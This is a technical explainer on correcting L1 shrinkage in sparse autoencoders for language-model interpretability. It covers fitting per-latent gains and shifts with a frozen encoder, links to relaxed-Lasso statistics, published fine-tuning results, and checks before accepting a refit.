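Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with a baseline designed to resemble real activations more closely, and the reconstruction errors were no longer unusually harmful. They also scaled the error vectors to a range of lengths. For ordinary autoencoders, the measured divergence stayed close to the new baseline. For autoencoders trained end to end to preserve the language model's outputs, it stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply.

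## Refitting a gain for each latent with the encoder frozen

When an analysis depends on the size of activations, the simplest lasting correction is to multiply each latent's activation by a constant fitted for that latent. These gains need fitting only once, whereas refinement solves a new optimization problem for every input. Wright and Sharkey proposed this correction for sparse autoencoders in 2024.

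### The procedure

1. Freeze the encoder, the decoder directions and the centre.
2. Insert a vector of gains $\mathbf{s}$, all starting at 1, between the encoder and the decoder, so that the reconstruction becomes $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i s_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$.
3. Collect model activations on text the autoencoder has not seen, and choose the gains that minimise the squared error alone, with no L1 penalty.
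4. Replace each decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ with $s_i\mathbf{d}_i$ and discard $\mathbf{s}$.

The refitted autoencoder has the same form as the original and takes the same compute to run, but its decoder directions no longer have unit length. The encoder's outputs are also still too low, because the correction happens only in the decoder. If the activations will be read directly, it is better to multiply each encoder row and encoder bias by $s_i$ instead. For positive gains, this corrects the activations and gives the same reconstructions, while the decoder directions keep their unit length.

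If every gain $s_i$ is positive, $s_i f_i$ is above zero on exactly the inputs where $f_i$ is, so L0 cannot change. A gain of zero would switch a latent off everywhere, and a negative gain would make it subtract its direction, so the fit needs a small positive lower limit on each gain. The encoder must stay frozen because the loss no longer penalizes extra active latents.

The encoder subtracts the centre before scoring the latents. If the refit also adjusts the centre, the encoder has to keep using the old value, or some latents could start or stop firing.

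### Solving for the gains

Write $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ for the centred input. The quantity to minimise is $\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{y} - \sum_j s_j f_j \mathbf{d}_j\|_2^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to each $s_i$ to zero gives one linear equation per latent:

$$\sum_j \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)}_{H_{ij}}\, s_j = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{y})\big].$$

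These are the normal equations of least squares. Each entry of $H$ is the product of how strongly two latents fire together and how much their directions overlap. The entry is zero if the latents never fire together or if their directions are at right angles.

To update one latent while all the other gains stay at 1, let $\mathbf{r}$ be the residual of the original autoencoder. Then

$$s_i = 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r})\big]}{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]}.$$

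The gain rises above 1 if the residual tends to point along the latent's direction when the latent fires. Inputs that activate the latent more strongly get more weight in the fit.

For a converged L1 autoencoder, we can calculate the numerator without looking at any residuals. Slightly rescaling a latent's encoder row and bias can't lower the training loss, which implies $\mathbb{E}[f_i(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r})] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\mathbb{E}[f_i]$. Substituting this into the single-latent update and into the full system gives

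$$s_i = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i]}{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{s} = \mathbf{1} + \frac{\lambda}{2}H^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu},$$

where $\mu_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i]$ and the second formula needs $H$ to be invertible. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent that always fires at 2 gets a single-latent gain of 1.25. This first update is above 1 for every live latent, but the joint solution can be below 1.

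The earlier example with latents A, B and C shows the difference. B and C are at right angles, and A has a cosine of 0.6 with each. Suppose every input contains B and C at strength 2 and no A. With $\lambda = 1$, the Lasso activations are 0.36 for A and 1.29 for B and C. The single-latent formula gives A a gain of 2.4, which raises its activation to 0.86 when it should be zero. Solving for the three gains jointly sets A's to zero and B's and C's to 1.56, which reconstructs the input exactly. With a positive lower limit, A's gain would stop at the limit. Single-latent updates can still reach the joint solution if they are applied one at a time, with the residual recomputed after each, in repeated passes through the latents until the gains settle.

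### One factor for all latents

The simplest refit uses the same gain for every latent. By the definition of relative reconstruction bias, the best common gain is $1/\gamma$. The input and its reconstruction are both measured from the centre so that the gain doesn't scale the centre too. Computing the gain takes only two averages. If $\gamma$ is 0.81, every activation rises by 23%.

A common factor mostly suits the strongest latents. In the earlier example with true strengths of 5 and 1, it corrects the strong latent almost exactly but leaves the weak one at 0.55. Separate gains would restore both, provided each latent's true strength never varies. A common factor may be enough to get reconstructions of about the right length, but it can't correct comparisons between latents, because it leaves every ratio of activations unchanged.

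### Direct solution or gradient descent

For 2,048 latents, $H$ has about 4.2 million entries and takes up 17 megabytes. An input with 22 active latents contributes to only 253 distinct pairs, so building $H$ takes little compute. An ordinary linear solver then finds the exact answer. For the 131,072 latents of the largest autoencoder from Bricken and colleagues, a full matrix would take up 69 gigabytes. Storing only the entries for latents that fire together could reduce this considerably.

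Gradient descent doesn't require building $H$ and can reuse the training code, but it is slow for rare latents. The curvature of the loss with respect to a gain is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]$, which is averaged over all inputs, including those where the latent is off. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 therefore has a thousandth of the curvature of an equally strong latent that fires on one in 100, and with a shared step size its gain takes about a thousand times as many steps to fit. Using an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, or dividing each latent's gradient by $\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]$, reduces the problem. Wright and Sharkey used gradient descent and advised training past apparent convergence when extremely rare latents matter.

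Both methods minimise the same convex function, so with enough steps they reach the same reconstruction error. If two latents have the same direction and always fire in the same proportion, many pairs of gains fit equally well, and a small penalty on the gains' distance from 1 selects one of them.

### What a gain cannot restore

A gain is a multiplication, whereas L1 shrinkage is closer to a subtraction. Take a latent with true strengths of 1 and 3 on equally many inputs, each shrunk by 0.5. The best gain is

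$$s = \frac{0.5\times 1 + 2.5\times 3}{0.5^2 + 2.5^2} = \frac{8}{6.5} = 1.23.$$

| True strength | Activation | After a gain of 1.23 | After a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.08 | 3 |

The strong activation ends up slightly too high, and the weak one is still 38% too low. More generally, suppose a latent's activations have mean $m$ and variance $v$ on the inputs where it fires, and each is too low by the same constant. The best gain then removes a fraction $m^2/(m^2+v)$ of the squared error, so a gain works best for latents that fire at nearly the same strength each time. The fraction is 69% here, and it would be half if the standard deviation equalled the mean.

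A shift is a constant $t_i$ added only when the latent is active, so the corrected activation is $s_i f_i + t_i$ if $f_i > 0$ and zero otherwise. For one latent, fitting $s_i$ and $t_i$ means finding the best straight line through its true strengths plotted against its activations. Fitting all latents jointly means solving a linear system with twice as many unknowns as for gains alone. Firing patterns stay the same if no corrected activation falls to zero or below.

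Adding a shift $t_i$ to a latent only when it is active requires an activation function that jumps from 0 to $t_i$ as the score crosses zero, which is a JumpReLU. An ordinary ReLU autoencoder can't do this, because adding the shift to the encoder bias would also switch on latents whose scores were just below zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that their Gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. As a control, they also fitted a rescale and a shift for each latent of a frozen L1 autoencoder.

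### Adding back the theoretical constant

A reader of Wright and Sharkey's post asked why they learned a scale instead of correcting the shrinkage analytically. In theory, the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each active latent, so one could add $\lambda/2$ back without fitting anything.

For a single latent in a converged autoencoder, the best straight-line correction adds exactly $\lambda/2$ to each active value and leaves the slope at exactly 1. The residual along the latent's direction averages $\lambda/2$ on active inputs, as in the refinement test, and has no linear trend with the activation because training can also rescale the encoder row.

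The trouble starts when every latent gets the shift at once. If all active latents receive a shift of $t$, the mean squared error changes by

$$-\lambda t\,L_0 + t^2 Q, \qquad\text{where}\quad Q = \mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{i\,\text{active}}\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2 .$$

When the active latents' directions are at right angles, $Q$ equals L0 and the best shift is $\lambda/2$. Positive overlaps make $Q$ larger because the shifts then point partly the same way. Once $Q$ exceeds twice L0, adding the full $\lambda/2$ makes the reconstruction worse than leaving the shrinkage uncorrected. For 50 active latents, this happens when the average cosine between their directions exceeds about 0.02.

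In the earlier example, where $\lambda/2 = 0.512$ and there are 50 active latents with a cosine of 0.05 between every pair, the penalty lowers each activation by only 0.15. Adding 0.512 to each activation makes it 0.36 too high and raises the squared error from 3.8 to 22.8. The best common shift is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{L_0}{Q}$, which gives the correct 0.15 here, but measuring $Q$ requires running the autoencoder on data.

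When latents overlap by different amounts, even the best common shift is wrong for individual latents, because the exact correction, $\frac{\lambda}{2}G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, changes with the active set and can be negative for some latents. *Trust, but verify* (Lederer, 2013) proves the equivalent result for the Lasso.

Encoder noise causes another problem, because the constant is right only on average over a latent's firings, some of which can be false. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a latent has an activation of 1 whenever it fires. On three quarters of those inputs its concept has a strength of 2, and on the rest the concept is absent and interference triggered the latent. The average shortfall is 0.5, as convergence requires. Adding 0.5 leaves the real activations too low at 1.5 and raises the false ones from 1 to 1.5.

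A gain of 1.5 would do the same in this case, but a gain is much safer when false activations are weak. A gain of 1.23 turns an activation of 0.01 into 0.012, whereas a shift of 0.5 turns it into 0.51. Anyone using a shift on an autoencoder with many barely active latents should check whether those weak activations mean anything. Removing them first would help but would also change L0.

### Least squares after the Lasso

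Statisticians have studied a similar correction for regression. They use the Lasso to select predictors, then discard its coefficients and re-estimate them by ordinary least squares on the selected predictors. In a sparse autoencoder, each input is a separate regression problem, with the decoder directions as predictors and the activations as coefficients. Least squares after the Lasso therefore corresponds most closely to the refinement test, which fits new activations for each input. A gain refit is more restricted because it fits only one number per latent, which applies to all inputs.

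Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, analysed how quickly the error falls as data accumulate. With $n$ data points, $p$ candidate predictors, $s$ relevant predictors and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the Lasso's prediction error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{s\log p/n}$. Refitting achieves at least this rate in general, even if the Lasso misses some relevant predictors, because those it misses have small coefficients. If the Lasso selects exactly the right set, the error after refitting is of order $\sigma\sqrt{s/n}$, without the $\log p$. The rate also improves if the selected set contains every relevant predictor and only a few irrelevant ones, since each irrelevant predictor gives least squares another coefficient with which to fit noise.

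They also ran simulations with 100 data points and 500 predictors, 5 of which mattered. Refitting made little difference when the true coefficients were very small, and clearly beat the Lasso when they were moderate. For large coefficients, removing the smallest Lasso coefficients before refitting worked better.

Meinshausen (2007) proposed a compromise called the relaxed Lasso, which uses one penalty to select predictors and a weaker one to estimate their coefficients. As Chzhen, Hebiri and Salmon (2017), in *On Lasso refitting strategies*, write it, the second stage minimises

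$$\frac{1}{2n}\|\mathbf{y}-X\boldsymbol\beta\|_2^2 + \phi\lambda\|\boldsymbol\beta\|_1$$

over the predictors selected in the first stage. Setting $\phi = 1$ gives the original Lasso, and $\phi = 0$ gives plain least squares. When predictors are at right angles, lowering $\phi$ moves gradually from soft thresholding to hard thresholding, which keeps the same coefficients but subtracts nothing from them. Adding back the full constant does the same for an autoencoder with orthogonal directions.

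Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, simplify the relaxed Lasso by averaging the Lasso and least-squares coefficients with weights $\phi$ and $1-\phi$. In their simulations, the Lasso generally did better than best subset selection when noise was high, because shrinkage kept it from fitting the noise. Best subset selection, which doesn't shrink coefficients, did better when noise was low. The relaxed Lasso roughly matched the better method in both cases.

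A partial correction can keep most of the benefit of a full refit. Liu (2026), in *Generalized Ridge Refitting for the Lasso and Prediction Improvement Bounds*, splits the improvement from refitting into a benefit from removing shrinkage, which is always positive, and a noise term that can help or hurt. For an average of the Lasso and least squares with weight $\phi$ on the Lasso, Liu's formulas give a benefit proportional to $1-\phi^2$ and a noise term proportional to $1-\phi$. Going halfway to least squares therefore keeps 75% of the benefit and only half of the noise term. Similarly, if the full refit gives a latent a gain of 1.4 and there is reason to distrust it, 1.2 is a sensible compromise.

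### When refitting hurts

Lederer compared the Lasso with its least-squares refit in simulations with 1,000 candidate predictors. The table gives the change in error after refitting, with each cosine calculated from his recipe for generating predictors:

| Data points | Relevant predictors | Cosine between predictors | Prediction error | Coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | −88% | −72% |
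| 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | −11% | +5% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.99 | −54% | −2% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 | −6% | +32% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.99 | +11% | +60% |
| 100 | 60 | 0.99 | +29% | +111% |

In the row with 20 relevant predictors and 100 data points, the Lasso missed about 8 relevant predictors and selected about 51 irrelevant ones. The refitted coefficients were further from the true values than all zeros would have been.

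In two rows, predictions improve while the coefficients get worse. For an autoencoder, that would mean better reconstructions from less accurate activations. A lower squared error after a refit is therefore weak evidence that the activations are now right, particularly when many overlapping latents fire together. The sizes of these changes don't apply to autoencoders, because the cosine of 0.99 between all predictors is far higher than expected between most decoder directions.

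Missing predictors can also do harm. *Some sharp performance bounds for least squares regression with $L_1$ regularization* (2009) notes that the relaxed Lasso can remove the bias if the first stage finds every relevant predictor, but may perform worse if the first stage sets some of them to zero. The paper therefore studies a method that removes the penalty only from large coefficients. As in the refinement test, a gain can absorb part of an overlapping concept whose own latent is off, though only if the two concepts often occur together.

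Chzhen and colleagues note that refitting by least squares can reverse a coefficient's sign, making the coefficient hard to interpret, so they study refits that keep the Lasso's signs. Requiring positive gains also preserves signs. They also consider a refit that limits the total change in the coefficients to $\lambda$ times the number of selected predictors, the amount the penalty would subtract if the predictors were orthogonal.

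To decide whether to refit at all, Lederer computes the correction for each selected coefficient and finds the share that would move towards zero. In the example with A, B and C, only A would, so the share is one third. Lederer refitted for prediction when the share was at most 0.4 and for coefficient estimates when it was at most 0.2, so this example would meet only the threshold for prediction. The natural equivalent for a gain refit is the share of gains below 1, though his thresholds come from regression simulations and may not suit autoencoders.

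### Gains for rare latents

A gain refit usually has plenty of data. With 100 million tokens and 2,048 gains to fit, a latent that fires on one token in 1,000 has 100,000 examples. But a latent that fires on one token in 10 million has only about ten, so its gain can easily overfit to them.

Suppose a latent fires $N$ times, its activations have a root mean square of $q$, and the residual along its direction has a standard deviation of $\tau$. If the firings are independent, the standard error of its single-latent gain is about $\tau/(q\sqrt{N})$. The correction it needs is about $(\lambda/2)/q$ if its activations don't vary much. The correction is larger than its standard error when

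$$N > \left(\frac{\tau}{\lambda/2}\right)^2 .$$

For $\lambda/2 = 0.5$, this takes more than 4 firings if $\tau$ is 1 and more than 36 if $\tau$ is 3. In practice it takes more, because a rare latent may fire many times in one document, and those firings are less informative than the same number spread over many documents.

A ridge penalty, which penalises squared distance, can keep poorly measured gains from moving too far. Adding $\kappa(s_i-1)^2$ to the total squared error changes the single-latent update to

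$$s_i = 1 + \frac{\sum f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r})}{\sum f_i^2 + \kappa},$$

where the sums run over all inputs. With $\kappa = 16$ and a typical activation of 2, a latent that fired 4 times gets half of its correction, and one that fired 400 times gets 99%. Held-out documents can be used to choose $\kappa$. A latent that never fired keeps a gain of 1.

*Lasso-Ridge Refitting* (2025) applies this kind of penalty to Lasso coefficients and proves that a large enough penalty preserves all their signs. Liu's general version allows a different penalty for each coefficient, so an autoencoder refit could use a stronger penalty for latents with especially noisy residuals.

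Pulling the gains of rare latents towards 1 assumes that these latents have no shrinkage, but they do in the one-latent model. Pulling the gains towards the common factor $1/\gamma$ instead gives rare latents the average correction by default. This may be too large, because the corrections that Wright and Sharkey learned on Pythia-70M were larger for frequent latents. Comparing both defaults on held-out text would show which works better for a particular autoencoder.

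Fitting the gains on more text doesn't reduce regression dilution. If many of a rare latent's firings are false, the best-fitting gain still leaves its real activations too low, and extra data only makes the estimate of that gain more precise.

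## Fine-tuning parts of the autoencoder without the penalty

Wright and Sharkey tested learned gains on their six Pythia-70m autoencoders and compared them with fine-tuning larger parts of the autoencoder. They tried six versions of fine-tuning, varying which other parameters could change along with the gains. In every version, they trained the gains on squared error alone, without the L1 penalty. As a control, they kept training the original autoencoder with the penalty.

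Every run used the same 100 million tokens of OpenWebText as the original training. Most versions converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, though the one that trained the whole encoder took longer. The percentages below are averages over the six layers:

| Parameters trained | Sharp rise in L0 | Fall in squared error | Perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | No | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Gains and decoder bias | No | 6.1% | 16.2% |
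| Gains, decoder bias and decoder directions | No | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Gains and encoder biases | Yes | – | – |
| Gains and both sets of biases | Yes | – | – |
| Gains, encoder biases and encoder rows | Yes | – | – |
| Control, with the penalty | No | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Wright and Sharkey left the three versions that trained the encoder out of their main comparison because they lost so much sparsity.

### Why training the encoder raises L0

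An encoder bias determines both which inputs a latent fires on and how strongly it fires. In a converged L1 autoencoder, if latent $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, raising its bias lowers the squared error at a rate of $\lambda p_i$ and raises the penalty at the same rate. Without the penalty, only the effect on the error remains, so gradient descent starts raising the bias of every live latent. This increases activations on inputs where the latent already fired, as intended, but also makes it fire on inputs whose scores were just below zero.

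Nothing left in the loss discourages these extra activations. With the penalty, activating another latent lowers the loss only if its direction has an inner product above $\lambda/2$ with the residual, whereas without the penalty any positive inner product is enough. If the residual is unrelated to the inactive latents' directions, about half of them have a positive inner product with it. Each latent that activates explains some of the residual, which limits how many more activate. With 512 coordinates, an exact solver never needs more than 512 active latents, but that is far above the L0 of 13 to 81 that these autoencoders started with.

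The earlier latent's encoder row gives scores of 2 or 3 on its concept and 0.6 on inputs that merely resemble it. If the concept appears in 1% of inputs and the lookalikes in 9%, a latent with a bias of −1 fires on 1% of inputs. Minimising squared error with the gain held at 1 moves the bias to −0.54. The lookalikes then get an activation of 0.06, so the latent fires on 10% of inputs. Training the gain as well brings this false activation below 0.01, but it still adds 1 to L0 on each of those inputs, as any nonzero activation does.

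### What the gains and the decoder recovered

Training only the gains achieved about two thirds of the improvement from training the full decoder on both measures, with 2,048 trainable parameters instead of about a million. Training the decoder bias as well added almost nothing. The control barely improved, so extra training doesn't explain the results.

Wright and Sharkey's table of results by layer omits the perplexity of the intact language model, but their average of 24.1% implies that it was about 40. That figure gives the share of the gap closed at each layer when they trained the full decoder:

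| Layer | Squared error per coordinate | Fall | Perplexity | Gap closed | L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0159 → 0.0154 | 3% | 93.8 → 78.8 | 28% | 0.887 → 0.977 |
| 2 | 0.0270 → 0.0257 | 5% | 76.2 → 69.5 | 18% | 0.868 → 0.948 |
| 3 | 0.0431 → 0.0379 | 12% | 85.3 → 75.2 | 22% | 0.845 → 0.931 |
| 4 | 0.0507 → 0.0454 | 10% | 85.1 → 75.7 | 21% | 0.861 → 0.923 |
| 5 | 0.0645 → 0.0582 | 10% | 67.6 → 61.8 | 21% | 0.868 → 0.929 |
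| 6 | 0.1167 → 0.1024 | 12% | 73.2 → 61.3 | 35% | 0.995 → 1.001 |

L0 stayed the same to two decimal places at every layer because the encoder was frozen. Wright and Sharkey's encoder doesn't subtract the decoder bias from its input, so they could train that bias without changing which latents fire.

At layer 1, the squared error fell by only 3%, yet the L2 ratio rose more than at any other layer and the perplexity gap shrank by more than a quarter. This is possibly because input vectors with large norms dominate the squared error, while the other two measures weight every token equally. Layer 6 improved the most on perplexity even though its L2 ratio was already close to 1, so the overall norm of its reconstructions can't have been the main problem there.

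The ratios at layers 2 to 5 remain well below 1, which can happen even after a successful repair. A reconstruction that misses part of the input is shorter than the input, even when its activations are accurate. If 15% of the squared length is still missing and all inputs are equally long, the L2 ratio should be about 0.92, as it is at layer 4. Wright and Sharkey likewise attribute the remaining shortfall to concepts the encoder misses and other errors the decoder can't repair.

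### What happens when decoder directions move

Training the full decoder improves the autoencoder further, but has the drawback of changing the latents' directions. The average cosine between a latent's new and original directions was 0.983, or a rotation of about 11 degrees. Rotations were larger for weak latents that fire often. Wright and Sharkey's plot uses the same colour for every cosine below 0.95, so it doesn't show how far the most affected directions rotated.

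Part of this rotation may be a repair in its own right. The L1 penalty doesn't contain the decoder, so the original training had already found the best directions of unit length for the shrunken activations. At convergence, the residual $\mathbf{r}$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f_i\,\mathbf{r}] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The initial pull on each direction is towards greater length, with no sideways component. But all the latents lengthen together, and those that fire together have to adjust to one another. Holding the decoder bias fixed and solving the least-squares problem gives the new directions

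$$\mathbf{d}_i' = \mathbf{d}_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \mathbb{E}[f_j]\,(M^{-1})_{ji}\,\mathbf{d}_j, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j].$$

If a latent never fires alongside another, its direction vector only gets longer. Suppose two equally common latents have directions at right angles and share half of their firings, both with an activation of 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the first direction becomes $1.33\,\mathbf{d}_1 - 0.17\,\mathbf{d}_2$, a rotation of 7 degrees. If both activations are 1, the rotation is 11 degrees. This fits the larger rotations of weak latents, but the formula doesn't clearly predict that frequent latents rotate more.

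In the example, fine-tuning moves each latent's direction away from its partner's. During L1 training, a latent can tilt towards the latents it often fires with, making up for some of what the penalty removed from them. Fine-tuning undoes this tilt. The method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoids the problem during training. It solves for sparse activations with an L1 penalty, then refits the non-zero ones without the penalty before updating the decoder, because shrunken activations would understate what each latent contributes.

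That account assumes that the autoencoder has converged and that the fine-tuning text resembles the original training text. On different text, the residual can contain new concepts, and a latent that often fires alongside a new concept can absorb part of that concept. The latent's top examples wouldn't reveal the change, because they stay the same when the encoder is frozen.

Checking whether a latent kept its meaning therefore requires looking at the decoder. *domain specific saes*, a post about autoencoders for specialised text, reports that fine-tuning a general autoencoder hardly changed its encoder weights and firing frequencies. To look for new concepts, the post compares each decoder direction with every direction in the original autoencoder and records the highest cosine similarity. After a refit, each latent's closest match should be its own former direction. For latents that moved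 a lot, one can also compare the output tokens that the old and new directions promote, and check whether removing the latent still has the same effect on the language model.

### Learned gains compared with theory

In the one-latent model, weak latents need larger gains than strong ones, every latent's average activation should rise by the same amount, and frequency should make no difference. Wright and Sharkey tested these predictions on the layer 5 autoencoder with the full decoder trained, excluding latents that were effectively dead, and found similar results at other layers:

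| Correlation with | Gain | Rise in average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Log of strength | −0.710 | −0.078 |
| Log of frequency | 0.786 | 0.569 |
| Log of strength, frequency held fixed | −0.501 | 0.378 |
| Log of frequency, strength held fixed | 0.652 | 0.646 |

The results for strength mostly agree with the theory. Stronger latents needed smaller gains, and strength had almost no overall correlation with the rise in activation, though the correlation was moderate when frequency was held fixed.

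The results for frequency contradict it. Frequent latents received larger gains and rises. They were also weaker on average, since the figures together imply a correlation of about −0.58 between log strength and log frequency. Their weakness explains only part of the pattern, because frequency and gain still have a correlation of 0.652 after controlling for strength.

Regression dilution seems a natural explanation, since rare latents probably have a larger share of false activations. Wright and Sharkey expected it not to affect the gains, because the noise arises in the encoder and the fine-tuned decoder can't remove it. The earlier formula for a single latent's gain partly supports them, because it depends only on $\lambda$ and the ratio $\mathbb{E}[f_i]/\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]$, regardless of how many activations are false.

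False activations can still lower the gain by making a latent's activations more uneven. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent that always fires at 1 gets a gain of 1.5. Another latent might fire at 0.1 on three quarters of its active inputs, mostly by mistake, and at 3.7 on the rest. Its average activation is also 1, but its gain is only 1.15, because the strong activations dominate the fit. If rare latents more often mix weak false activations with strong real ones, they will get smaller gains than other latents with the same average activation. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent fits this description, since it fires rarely and is much less specific at low activations.

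This explanation is an inference that Wright and Sharkey didn't test. A first test would be to compare each learned gain with the formula's value, since the formula already accounts for uneven activations. If the gains of rare latents fell well below the formula's values, a more likely cause would be that gradient descent converges slowly on those latents.

All these results come from one small language model, one dictionary size and one L1 coefficient. Wright and Sharkey don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, or give separate figures for held-out text. With 100 million tokens, overfitting is unlikely for common latents, but it could affect rare ones. A reader commented on the post to ask whether a larger autoencoder would benefit as much.

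### Later fine-tuning

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used the same method at a larger scale, on autoencoders for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents each. They froze the encoder and trained the gains and decoder on reconstruction error alone. They report no figures from before the fine-tuning, so its effect on these autoencoders is unknown.

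Ge and colleagues removed unwanted latents before fine-tuning, including any whose largest activation was below 1. Because of shrinkage, this order can remove latents that fine-tuning could have raised above the cutoff. If the penalty subtracts 0.3, for example, a latent with a true maximum of 1.2 reaches only 0.9 and is removed. Fitting the gains first would avoid this.

Fine-tuning after training never became routine. SAELens, a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, used to include settings for it, but version 6 removed them in a clean-up of options that the migration guide describes as rarely used or legacy.

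Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, fine-tuned whole autoencoders against the language model's output. His loss combines the squared error with the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and those it makes from the reconstruction:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

He resets $\alpha$ on every batch so that the two terms are equal. The total then stays on the scale of the original squared error, so a sparsity penalty tuned for the first phase of training keeps roughly the same strength. Fine-tuning on 25 million tokens cut the increase in cross-entropy from the reconstructions by 20% to 50%. If the intact model's perplexity was 40, Wright and Sharkey's decoder results correspond to a reduction of about 19% on the same measure.

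For L1 autoencoders, Karvonen kept the penalty because he trained the encoder too. He adjusted it by 0.1% at a time, lowering it when L0 was below target and raising it otherwise. This prevents the loss of sparsity that Wright and Sharkey saw, but the penalty still pushes activation magnitudes down somewhat.

In his experiments, fine-tuning also substantially improved predictions with TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty. On one of them, a rank-2 change to the weights captured more than half of the benefit. Multiplying every decoder direction by the same factor would be a full-rank change, so much of what fine-tuning corrected in that autoencoder must have been something other than uniformly low activations. A smaller perplexity gap after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that shrinkage caused the gap.

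Karvonen then ran SAEBench, a set of tests for practical uses of autoencoders, on versions fine-tuned for 15 million tokens. The ReLU autoencoders got better at representing known concepts with single latents. They also improved on a test of whether one fact about a subject, such as a city's location, can be changed without disturbing others. But they got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The TopK autoencoders changed less, and their changes were less consistent. He suggests shrinkage and the ReLU autoencoders' poorer initial reconstructions as possible reasons for the difference.

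*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* also keeps a sparsity term while training all the weights, and holds L0 at the original autoencoder's value. It replaces the ReLU with a flexible curve with 20 adjustable numbers, shared by all latents. Most of the improvement over L1 autoencoders disappeared in a control experiment with the curve frozen. Unlike a gain, this kind of curve can bend the relation between score and activation, so it could correct weak and strong activations by different proportions.

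### Checks before accepting a refit

A refit should pass these checks on documents that played no part in training or fitting:

1. Compare the active latents before and after, token by token. With a frozen encoder they should match exactly. A mismatch usually means that the refit changed a centre that the encoder also uses, or that a gain reached zero.
2. Compare the squared error with that of a control trained for equally long with the penalty. Wright and Sharkey's control improved by 0.2%, so a gain refit that improves by 0.3% has done very little. γ should be close to 1, but the L2 ratio need not be.
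3. Fit the gains separately on two halves of the fitting documents. Where the two values for a rare latent disagree widely, pull its gain back towards a default.
4. Repeat Gao and colleagues' refinement test. The average change should now be close to zero, as it was for TopK in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Look at weak and strong activations separately, because a single gain corrects them unequally.
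5. If the decoder directions moved, compare the result with a gains-only refit on the same documents. Unless the extra improvement matters for the planned analysis, keep the original directions. Otherwise, inspect every latent whose cosine with its old direction is below about 0.95.

The next check is to put the reconstructions into the language model and measure both perplexity and the KL divergence from its original predictions. Perplexity alone is not enough because it can improve when a reconstruction changes the model's predictions. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report reconstructions that lower cross-entropy by 0.20 compared with the intact model. Their method uses the correct next token to choose which layer to reconstruct. Whatever caused the improvement, it shows that the reconstructions changed the model's behavior.

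Refitted activations should also be tested in interventions, because activations that reconstruct equally well can have different effects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, refitted the active latents of each input without increasing the reconstruction error. In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, they transferred the activations of 12 latents between sentences with singular and plural subjects to test whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". The encoder's activations produced the switch in 175 of 304 cases. The refitted activations, rescaled so that the total change to the model's vectors had the same length, failed to produce 11 of those switches and produced one new one. When they were rescaled instead to have the same overall effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, the model made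 the same choice as with the encoder's activations in every case.

Zhang and colleagues caution that agreement with the original encoder doesn't establish which intervention is more faithful to the model. Some disagreement is expected with an L1 autoencoder because the original intervention was too weak. Before using refitted activations in an intervention study, it is worth rerunning a sample of the interventions with both the original and refitted activations, once at their natural strengths and once with their overall effects on the output matched. Differences that disappear after matching come from strength alone, while any that remain show that the refit changed the balance between latents or their directions.

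## Deciding between a refit and a retrained autoencoder

A refit corrects the size of activations but keeps the latents that L1 training produced. If the penalty also made the learned directions worse, only further training can repair them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much a refit can recover by comparing ordinary L1 autoencoders, the same autoencoders with corrected magnitudes, and Gated autoencoders trained from scratch.

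### The rescale-and-shift control

They trained L1 autoencoders on the neuron activations of GELU-1L with a range of coefficients and froze all the weights. They then learned a rescaling $r_i$ and a shift $t_i$ for each latent. If $z_i$ is the frozen encoder's score before the ReLU, the new activation is

$$f_i = \begin{cases}\max(e^{r_i} z_i + t_i,\ 0) & \text{if } z_i > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

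The refit can't activate a latent that was off, although a negative shift can turn off a weak one.

The refit removed the shrinkage but only slightly improved the trade-off between loss recovered and L0. Gated autoencoders with the same number of latents still had a much better trade-off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published these results as curves, so no single percentage describes how much of the gap the refit closed.

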